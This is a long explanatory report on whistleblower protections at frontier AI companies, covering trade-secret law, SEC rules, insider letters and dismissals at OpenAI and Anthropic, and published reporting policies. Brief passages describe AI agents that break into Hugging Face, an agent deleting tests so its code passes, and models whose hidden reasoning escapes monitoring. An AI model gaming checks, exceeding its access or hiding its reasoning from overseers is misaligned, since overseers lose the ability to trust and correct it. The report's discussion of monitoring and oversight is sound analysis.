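A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. In the United States a company can sue someone who reveals one, and stealing one can be a crime. But since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given insiders immunity under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include a secret in a lawsuit if they file the document under seal, so the public cannot read it.

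An engineer who believes her company broke California's frontier AI law by skipping tests can send the test plan to the state attorney general in confidence without trade-secret liability. She has no such immunity if she sends it to a journalist, or if she thinks a release was dangerous but legal. The immunity does not excuse breaking into a colleague's account to get the plan, and it does not expressly protect her if the company sues for breach of contract.

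Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements or point to a policy that does. An employer that does neither cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee in a trade-secret case, but it can still sue for its ordinary losses.

Claiming the immunity can be expensive. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued an employee, Timothy Loftus, who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. Loftus claimed the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because the court did not yet have the facts to decide whether he qualified.

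### Rule 21F-17 and the complaint about OpenAI

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces US investor-protection law. Its Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible breach of securities law. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) explains that the rule covers both enforcing a confidentiality agreement to prevent such contact and threatening to do so.

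The rule therefore partly addresses clauses that deter people from speaking even when no court enforces them. In 2015 the SEC fined KBR, an engineering company, $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of no case in which KBR had stopped someone from contacting the agency. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements required departing employees to give up whistleblower awards.

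In July 2024, a lawyer for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers made a similar accusation in a letter to the SEC. The lawyer wrote that the company's agreements had barred staff from reporting securities violations to the agency and had made them waive any right to an award, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024). The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. An award from a large case could replace the equity that an employee loses by speaking, so the waiver would have removed their main chance of compensation.

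Another complaint in the letter was that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, according to Whistleblower Network News. The whistleblowers' law firm called the agreements illegal, but no court or agency has publicly ruled on whether they are. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that the company had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

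Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who has campaigned against restrictive agreements for over a decade, wrote to Altman on 1 August that OpenAI's terms might be stifling reports to regulators. No result of the SEC complaint has become public. Debevoise, a law firm that advises companies, wrote in March 2026 that the agency now gives less weight to enforcing the rule.

Even with strict enforcement, the rule would cover only some AI safety concerns. An engineer who tells the SEC that a model could help terrorists is not necessarily reporting a breach of securities law. She might be reporting one if the company had told investors that the model passed its safety tests when she knew it had not. Anthropic's listing makes such cases more likely there, because the company has now given investors hundreds of pages of statements, many about safety. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to include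 a similar ban on gagging clauses in its AI whistleblower bill.

### What the companies now promise

On the day of Grassley's letter, Altman said that in May OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees, along with the provisions that let it cancel vested equity. His account went further than the May statement, which had kept mutual non-disparagement clauses in place.

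Anthropic also used non-disparagement clauses. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, though it had never tied them to vested equity. He said the company had begun removing them in June, that people who had signed one were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce a clause against anyone who raised safety concerns.

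Anthropic promised in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that any non-disparagement clause it offered would not stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. The company can still ask for silence on other subjects, such as a pay dispute, and it can rewrite the policy, as it did when it dropped its promise to pause. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have made comparable public commitments.

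These promises cover criticism, but staff at all these companies still sign confidentiality agreements when they join. An engineer who wants to tell the public that her team skipped two tests needs to know whether that fact is confidential. Usually only the company's lawyers can tell her for certain, and asking them reveals that she is thinking of speaking out.

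## Insider letters, resignations and dismissals from 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, some current and former staff of frontier AI companies have, despite these agreements, published open letters, resigned with warnings, or disputed their employers' stated reasons for dismissing them. Most known cases come from OpenAI. Its safety problems may be worse than its rivals', but it also gets more press attention and has often let its researchers criticise it on social media.

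### Two departures in spring 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, after an internal investigation into leaks. It was unclear at the time what they had allegedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

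He gave his side two months later on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most valuable secrets, and had sent it to board members after a serious security incident. He said managers reprimanded him for this and later told him the memo was why they were dismissing him instead of giving him a warning. By his account, the alleged leak was a planning document about safety that he had shown to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI replied that his security concerns had not led to his departure and disputed much of what he had said about its work.

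Both accounts could be partly true. Aschenbrenner admits that he gave a company document to outsiders, which would have been a convenient reason to fire him if OpenAI wanted to get rid of a critic. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, finds it credible that this was a pretext, and notes that Aschenbrenner at least knew exactly what he was fired for. Aschenbrenner's worry about security was also reasonable. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into one of OpenAI's internal discussion forums early in 2023 and that the company had not told the public.

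Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's superalignment team together, resigned in the same week of May 2024. On 17 May, the day Vox exposed the exit agreements, Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

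OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Eleven days after Leike's posts, it announced the Safety and Security Committee, but Altman sat on the committee until that September. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month. He could complain without revealing a secret because OpenAI's promise of computing power was public, and he only had to say that his team had been short of it.

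### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, one was at Google DeepMind after a period at Anthropic, and one had left DeepMind. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatory still at DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name.

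The signatories argued, as Ganz and Koch later did, that laws focused on illegal activity do not cover many AI risks. They asked companies to accept four principles instead.

**No ban on criticism.** A company would neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over "risk-related concerns", and would not interfere with a critic's vested equity. This commitment was aimed at OpenAI's exit agreements. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, defined a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in future. His definition covers dangers that break no law, but it would still let a company forbid a departing employee from complaining about her pay.

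Companies would provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Verification matters because employees who have only their employer's word that a hotline is anonymous may reasonably suspect that someone can trace their messages. Including recipients outside the company would also prevent a board from suppressing a problem it prefers not to hear about.

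**Open criticism.** Staff could raise concerns about risks publicly, as well as with the board and regulators, provided they protected trade secrets. Saunders distinguishes trade secrets, which a rival could use to copy a system, from the much larger category of confidential information, which includes internal discussions and facts about safety measures that give no competitive advantage. By his definitions, the engineer who knows that her team skipped two tests has confidential information but probably not a trade secret.

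The signatories asked companies not to punish anyone who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. They accepted that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed, but until then they wanted the freedom to go straight to the public.

The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee seems to decide whether the other routes have failed. If a regulator spends three months on her report and concludes that the model is safe, she may think the process has failed, while the company will think it has worked. Without some version of this principle, however, a company could satisfy the signatories by setting up a good hotline and ignoring the reports it receives.

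OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was important, and already had an anonymous hotline. It had dropped its ban on criticism two weeks before the letter appeared, after the press coverage. In October 2024, Anthropic promised to let people raise safety concerns despite any non-disparagement clause, which came close to the letter's principle against gagging critics. No frontier AI company appears to have publicly accepted all four principles.

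### Former employees go to court

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which its non-profit would have given up control of the business. Four months later, twelve former employees asked the federal court hearing Elon Musk's lawsuit to accept an amicus brief, a document from people who are not parties to a case but think they can help the court decide it. The law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group, which included Kokotajlo and Saunders.

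They argued that the non-profit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that the company had used it to recruit staff. Some had joined because they believed the non-profit would keep control, so ending it would break a promise to them as well as to donors. They could describe what managers had told new employees more convincingly than Musk's lawyers could. OpenAI replied that the non-profit would remain and that the business was only taking a legal form that Anthropic already had.

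On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all. It attributed the decision to discussions with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The former employees therefore got most of what they wanted, but the officials who could block the restructuring probably had more influence on the decision. The brief also depended on an earlier success, OpenAI's release of former staff from the terms of its old exit agreement. Without that release, any of the twelve who had signed the agreement would have risked their equity by criticising the company in court.

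### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a vice-president who led its work on rules for how people may use its products. She had opposed "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT feature that would let adults have erotic conversations. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that she had told colleagues the feature could harm users, and that she doubted the company could keep teenagers away from it or block material involving the sexual exploitation of children.

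OpenAI's stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The company praised her contributions and denied that her departure was connected to the issues she had raised.

The timing is suspicious, but people who object to a product can also mistreat colleagues, and outsiders have seen no evidence for or against the allegation. In March OpenAI postponed adult mode, saying it had more important work to do. Nobody has shown that her objections influenced the delay.

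### More than a thousand signatures

By July 2026, criticism of the speed of AI development had become much more respectable inside the companies. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, staff from several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,171 a day later. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it.

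The signatories warned that AI companies might soon automate their own research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is the problem the race model describes. They therefore asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to control how fast automated AI research advances, but they did not ask anyone to use those controls yet.

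The request was limited enough that people who disagreed about much else could support it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

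Signing was much safer than it had been in 2024 because company leaders signed too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief AI scientist and senior people at Google. Like the staff letter that helped restore Altman in November 2023, this one shows that large numbers of staff will sign when their leaders approve. Jasmine Wang, a signatory who was a safety researcher at OpenAI, estimated that the 1,386 people who eventually signed were 8% to 10% of all frontier company staff, which implies a total workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000.

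OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing AI development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement" on the need for such tools. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts both OpenAI and Anthropic as endorsers of the letter.

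Endorsing the letter required little of the companies, since the work would fall mainly to governments and no company had to delay anything. The letter probably did make it easier for Amodei to publish his own call for a slower pace in September, and for Altman to agree with him. Later that month, OpenAI and other AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to independent assessments of their safety controls. That commitment is useful, but it doesn't provide a way to pace the whole industry.

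### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that could improve itself. In a post that more than 100 million people viewed, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

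He had moved to Anthropic only in May, reportedly because he thought it was more open about safety than OpenAI. In late August METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published findings on the Hugging Face attack that alarmed him. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he took his concerns to his managers and considered moving to a safety job at Anthropic, but decided even that would make him complicit in the race. He also talked to Kokotajlo, who told him quitting was the right decision.

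Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon left after four. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he therefore had nothing more to gain from raising the company's valuation. His first shares would have vested in November, the month that Anthropic listed. The size of his grant is not public. He still held equity in OpenAI, which he also criticised, and would be richer if it succeeded.

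His allegations were less specific than the headlines suggested. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he argued that the race would lead to this later because companies under pressure "have to cut corners". He also said that fear of OpenAI and of China sometimes seemed excessive inside Anthropic and helped people justify pushing ahead. Enmity plays a similar role in the race model.

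Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems follow human intentions) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about what staff believe. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger wrote this under his own name when the company was about ten weeks from its listing. Anthropic's staff seem able to say alarming things without leaving, at least on this subject.

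Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". The essay may have been partly a response to Coxon, but Amodei had already signed the July letter, and such essays usually take more than four days to write.

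On 5 October Coxon told a New York City Council hearing that "we do not know how to control any AI system yet" and called for a slowdown. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that Kokotajlo and former Google DeepMind employee Alex Turner also testified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the council's speaker warned that she could subpoena them. Coxon's warning reached a larger audience than any earlier insider's, though he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any law or promise.

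### OpenAI's dispute over readable reasoning

The most serious dispute over dismissals began with a technical question. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If an AI agent is asked to make a program pass its tests and plans to delete the tests instead, a person or another AI model reading its chain of thought may notice the plan and stop it. Researchers call a model monitorable if people can detect this kind of behaviour by watching it.

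Reasoning models write out their steps because doing so makes them better at mathematics and programming, and it is partly luck that this also lets overseers monitor them. Engineers could instead design a model that does more of the work inside its network, where the intermediate steps are numbers that nobody can easily read. Such a model might reason for longer and be more capable, but overseers would learn less from its chain of thought.

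A 2025 paper led by Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni argued that developers should preserve this window into their models. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Korbak and Balesni later joined OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed efforts to build more opaque models, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the fullest account of the case.

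Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to agree to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI discussion channel with about two dozen members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He said that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. After OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, he said, he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

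If all the companies agreed to give up opaque designs, none would lose ground to a rival by doing so, and all could still read their models' reasoning. The agreement would be hard to check, however, because companies keep their models' designs secret.

The Hugging Face attack made the question urgent. OpenAI's researchers used the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened, so a more opaque model would have left them with less evidence. OpenAI also let METR investigate. Korbak complained internally that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property away from outsiders. The company settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak METR's main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the records, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's internal system and Signal, an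 encrypted messaging app.

### The phone inspections and dismissals

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused" but also worried about starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI announced an internal investigation into the leak within weeks.

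Security staff called Korbak, Balesni, Wang and others to meetings and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said that the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see their Signal messages with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set messages to delete automatically. A week later, around the start of October, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

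The researchers described different reasons. Korbak was told that he had broken the company's trust by dealing with an outside organisation through "unsanctioned channels", but he said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni understood that OpenAI suspected him of leaking intellectual property. Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access to the account, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

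All three say they never received a written explanation and deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt specifically denies giving any to The Information. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI cited their use of disappearing messages as one reason for dismissing them, although Korbak calls the practice basic security in Silicon Valley. OpenAI said it had not approved Signal for such work but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

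OpenAI's research leaders published a longer defence on 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found clear violations of the policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. They did not explain the breach, because the company generally keeps employment matters private. They also wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

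Several facts favour the researchers. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR and authorised Balesni to talk to Greenblatt. All three had recently publicly criticised the speed or safety of AI development, and Balesni had taken his proposal to a board member. If OpenAI had a much stronger case than the one it gave the researchers, it could have explained that case to them in writing without making it public.

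But someone had apparently given The Information details of an unreleased design, and OpenAI had good reason to look for that person. Disappearing messages also destroy evidence that could clear an innocent person. OpenAI had other grounds to fear insiders. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* reports that on 13 October the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of another OpenAI engineer, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive meeting room. Anthropic is wary of the same kind of leak. When it gave METR's staff "employee-like access" in the autumn, it told its employees not to discuss model architectures with them.

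The dismissals could also have been unfair without anyone planning to punish critics. An investigator looking for a leak will start with the people who talk to outsiders most, and at an AI company many of them are safety researchers. These researchers will therefore be caught breaking the same rules on unapproved apps and outside contacts more often than salespeople. OpenAI could check for this by seeing whether it dismissed other staff who had used Signal for work, including others it questioned. A court could ask for those records if the researchers sued.

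### The October letter and what followed

The three researchers published an open letter on 8 October to OpenAI's board members, Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces their accompanying posts, in which Wang warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

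The letter itself was milder. The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to place outside safety assessors inside the company, to keep its frontier models monitorable, and to support open discussion between its safety staff and outside researchers. They also wanted clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

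Before the letter became public, a research leader had told OpenAI's staff that the company "strongly agreed" with its recommendations. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it. He thinks the company could prove its sincerity only by giving something up, for example by adopting rules that clearly protect staff who work with outside assessors. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute, but staff who saw three colleagues lose their jobs in one afternoon would have reason to be careful.

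In mid-November, the same week California sued the company, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors will get access to some unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will study bad behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

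This partly meets the researchers' request, but Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer, which included employee-like access. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and may speak only to certain staff. None of them will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. METR had proposed a broader study, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

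Apollo may not publish anything it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a monitoring alarm, Apollo could publish this only if it found the alarm in the records or OpenAI confirmed the account. The condition guards against mistakes and grudges, but it also makes testimony from frightened employees less useful, because they take a risk by speaking and the public may never learn what they said.

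All three researchers objected that the arrangement would let OpenAI hide whatever it wanted. Balesni recalled that assessors were already negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had promised access like an employee's, and nobody had a good answer. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says broader work will follow, including a second study by Transluce in early 2027.

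### Which demands succeeded

| Case | Claim or request | Company's answer | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, dismissed April 2024 | OpenAI punished him for a security memo to the board | His security concerns were not the reason | No known concession |
| Jan Leike, resigned May 2024 | Products came before safety, and his team lacked computing power | Altman agreed there was more to do | OpenAI dissolved his team and created a safety committee |
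| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | Four principles on criticism, anonymity and retaliation | OpenAI pointed to its record and hotline | Promises to allow criticism, but no company accepted all four principles |
| Former staff's court brief, April 2025 | The non-profit should keep control of OpenAI | The non-profit would remain | It kept control, after talks with two attorneys general |
| Opponent of adult mode, dismissed January 2026 | She warned of harm to users | It dismissed her for discrimination, which she denies | OpenAI postponed the feature, with no proven link |
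| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Tools to slow the industry if necessary | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it | Company leaders backed pacing, with no binding limit |
| Jacob Coxon, resigned September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic are racing recklessly | Anthropic's alignment lead agreed that the danger was real | Testimony to New York's council |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, dismissed autumn 2026 | OpenAI dismissed them for their safety work | A breach of trust, not their concerns | Outside assessors, with less access than Altman promised |

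Letters have been most effective when someone with power over the company wanted the same thing. OpenAI's non-profit kept control because two attorneys general could have blocked the restructuring. In November 2023 the staff had power because they could all leave. The "Right to Warn" signatories had neither a powerful ally nor the threat of mass departure, and the demand that companies met most fully was one OpenAI had already conceded under pressure from the press.

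Companies have also been quick to support requests that demanded little of them, such as asking a government to develop tools. They have conceded least on requests that would let insiders bypass them. No company has promised to tolerate the public release of confidential safety information, even as a last resort. Eight cases are too few to establish a rule, and in several of them the company might have acted anyway.

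The public record is also a poor sample of what happens inside the companies. It covers people who were willing to go public, many of whom had savings, other job offers or unusually strong convictions. An employee who raised a danger, received a bad pay review and stopped complaining would not appear in it. Neither would one whose settlement with the company required both sides to keep quiet.

In November 2026 NDTV reported that OpenAI staff had warned managers and the board about weak internal security before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about competing with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI replied that it kept its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled storage. If the report is right, Aschenbrenner's colleagues had raised much the same problem as he did, more than a year before his dismissal, and the public learned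 of their warnings only four years later.

Successful warnings are probably even harder to find. If a tester persuades her manager to fix a model before its release, nobody has a reason to write an open letter about it. The known cases therefore overstate how often companies ignore their staff, but they also leave out people who were too afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger.

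## Company reporting channels and published disclosure policies

Most employees with a safety concern tell a manager rather than write an open letter. If that fails, they may try the company's internal reporting channel, such as a hotline or a direct line to the board. Three-quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards had first raised the problem inside their companies, according to the agency's 2021 report. *AI Companies*, the page of the AI Whistleblower Initiative's (AIWI's) campaign for companies to publish their reporting policies, cites this figure. AIWI also published Ganz and Koch's guide.

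### A concern's path through OpenAI

On 12 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) issued a new version of its Raising Concerns Policy, the most detailed such policy that any frontier AI company has published. If the engineer whose team skipped two of ten safety tests worked there, OpenAI would encourage her to discuss the problem with colleagues and managers first. If she were uncomfortable doing that, or it didn't help, she could go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a hotline that Compliance manages.

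OpenAI's reporting line accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance reply without learning who wrote them. OpenAI says it cannot see the metadata that might identify the person reporting. But if only six people know that tests were skipped, for example, their managers may be able to guess who reported it.

The next step depends on how Compliance classifies her report. OpenAI defines "Misconduct" as a breach of law or company policy, and gives intentional violations of its rules on safe testing as an example. An "AI Safety Concern" is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The company's examples include non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework, so the skipped tests could count as either.

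If Compliance treats an engineer's concerns as a report of misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents, interviews the people involved and judges whether anyone broke a rule. The investigator then discusses the findings with departments such as HR and reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. The engineer should normally get an update within 30 days of her report.

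Compliance and subject-matter experts review a safety concern without a formal investigation, checking only whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. They may conclude that the proper process took place or pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The two-day and 30-day targets appear only in the misconduct procedure.

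A compliance officer can more easily find out who approved a release than whether the model was safe, and researchers often disagree in good faith about safety. But if executives knew that tests were skipped and accepted the risk, the review can end there even if they were wrong to accept it.

Her report could also fail if compliance finds an anonymous message too vague to pursue, or if the manager who hears the investigator's findings cares more about the launch date than about the tests. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no way for a reporter to appeal the outcome or take her concern directly to the Safety and Security Committee.

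### OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies compared

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025, covering breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the policy's main terms.

| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services; also former staff and others where EU law requires it | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators |
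| On what | Breaches of law or company policy, and any good-faith concern about harm from its AI | Suspected breaches of the RSP; unpublished policies cover other misconduct |
| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, through NAVEX, an outside reporting service |
| Who receives the report | Compliance, for safety concerns | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |
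| Access to the board | Compliance may escalate a concern to a board committee | AIWI describes no direct route |
| Protection from retaliation | OpenAI forbids it, including subtle forms, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management" | Anthropic regards internal reports of RSP breaches as legally protected; AIWI wants to clarify the legal basis |
| Going to government | Always allowed, without telling the company | AIWI describes no such clause; staff keep their rights under the law |
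| Checks on the system | No published commitment | Monitoring, with internal and external reviews |

OpenAI's policy is better for an employee who notices a danger that breaks no rule. Anthropic lists three channels, including a forum for suggesting safety improvements where the employee could raise the danger, but its anonymous channel is for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Since Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, employees can no longer use the anonymous channel to report a failure to pause.

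In December 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's seven founders. Reports about him go to the president, Daniela Amodei, who is also a founder. Kaplan can understand a disputed test result without help, which a compliance officer probably cannot. But an employee who thinks the company is rushing a release may not want to tell someone who would gain so much from the release.

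OpenAI's Compliance team is somewhat further from the company's top leadership, though AIWI could not tell how independent it is of executives and lawyers. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board govern the reporting channel and that officers and directors see the reports and the company's responses every quarter.

Employees may not be able to enforce either company's promise against retaliation in court. AIWI notes that US technology companies usually employ people "at will", meaning the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and that such contracts may override a policy. OpenAI's exception for performance management is also a weakness, since a bad review is one of the easiest ways to punish a critic.

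OpenAI's policy is clearest about reporting to government. Staff may go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress, and OpenAI points them to the California attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The policy lists media leaks as misconduct, and only its EU appendix mentions circumstances in which the law may protect someone who goes public. It also lists the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn say this was among the reasons the company gave them.

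### The campaign to publish policies

AIWI began its campaign in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company staff, lawyers and academics. It measures openness in levels, and a company at Level 0 discloses only that it has a policy, perhaps with a contact address and a general promise not to retaliate.

To reach Level 1, the company must publish the policy itself, including who it protects, how investigations work, how long they take, and whether employees can enforce their rights under it. Level 2 requires evidence that the system works, such as the number of reports and retaliation complaints, the share of reports that are anonymous, and how many people left the company after reporting.

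When the campaign began, five of the six companies AIWI examined had not published a policy: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and the French developer Mistral. Anthropic has since published one, but the other four appear not to have. AIWI's campaign page still lists only OpenAI at Level 1, which is probably out of date, although Anthropic's policy covers only one subject. No company has reached Level 2.

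Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish at most fragments of their whistleblowing policies. Google has a general code of conduct, but AIWI cites a study of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands that placed Google among the bottom three. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked several of them whether they had a whistleblowing policy and whether it was public. xAI answered that it had one but kept it private. It had told the institute in July 2025 that this was because the policy applied only to its employees. That is a weak reason, because people considering a job at xAI might also want to know how it treats employees who complain.

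Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questioned how much of OpenAI's original 2024 policy was public relations, since the policy came after the row over exit agreements. AIWI reviewed that version with contributions from six specialists and made 13 recommendations. It found that the 2026 version significantly or partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. This assessment compares the policy's text with AIWI's own recommendations and doesn't show whether OpenAI follows the policy.

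There is much less evidence about what staff think. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that many did not know about, understand or trust their company's channel. One said of the procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected that using them would lead to subtle consequences rather than dismissal. AIWI does not say how many interviews it held, so they cannot show how common these problems are. It has also designed an anonymous survey about barriers to speaking up, which screens out impostors with questions that only industry insiders could answer. No results appear to be public yet.

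### What hotline records show

The best evidence that internal channels are useful comes from other industries. Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 US listed companies, using the number of reports at each company to measure how much its channel was used. According to AIWI's summary, companies with more reports had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and for smaller amounts.

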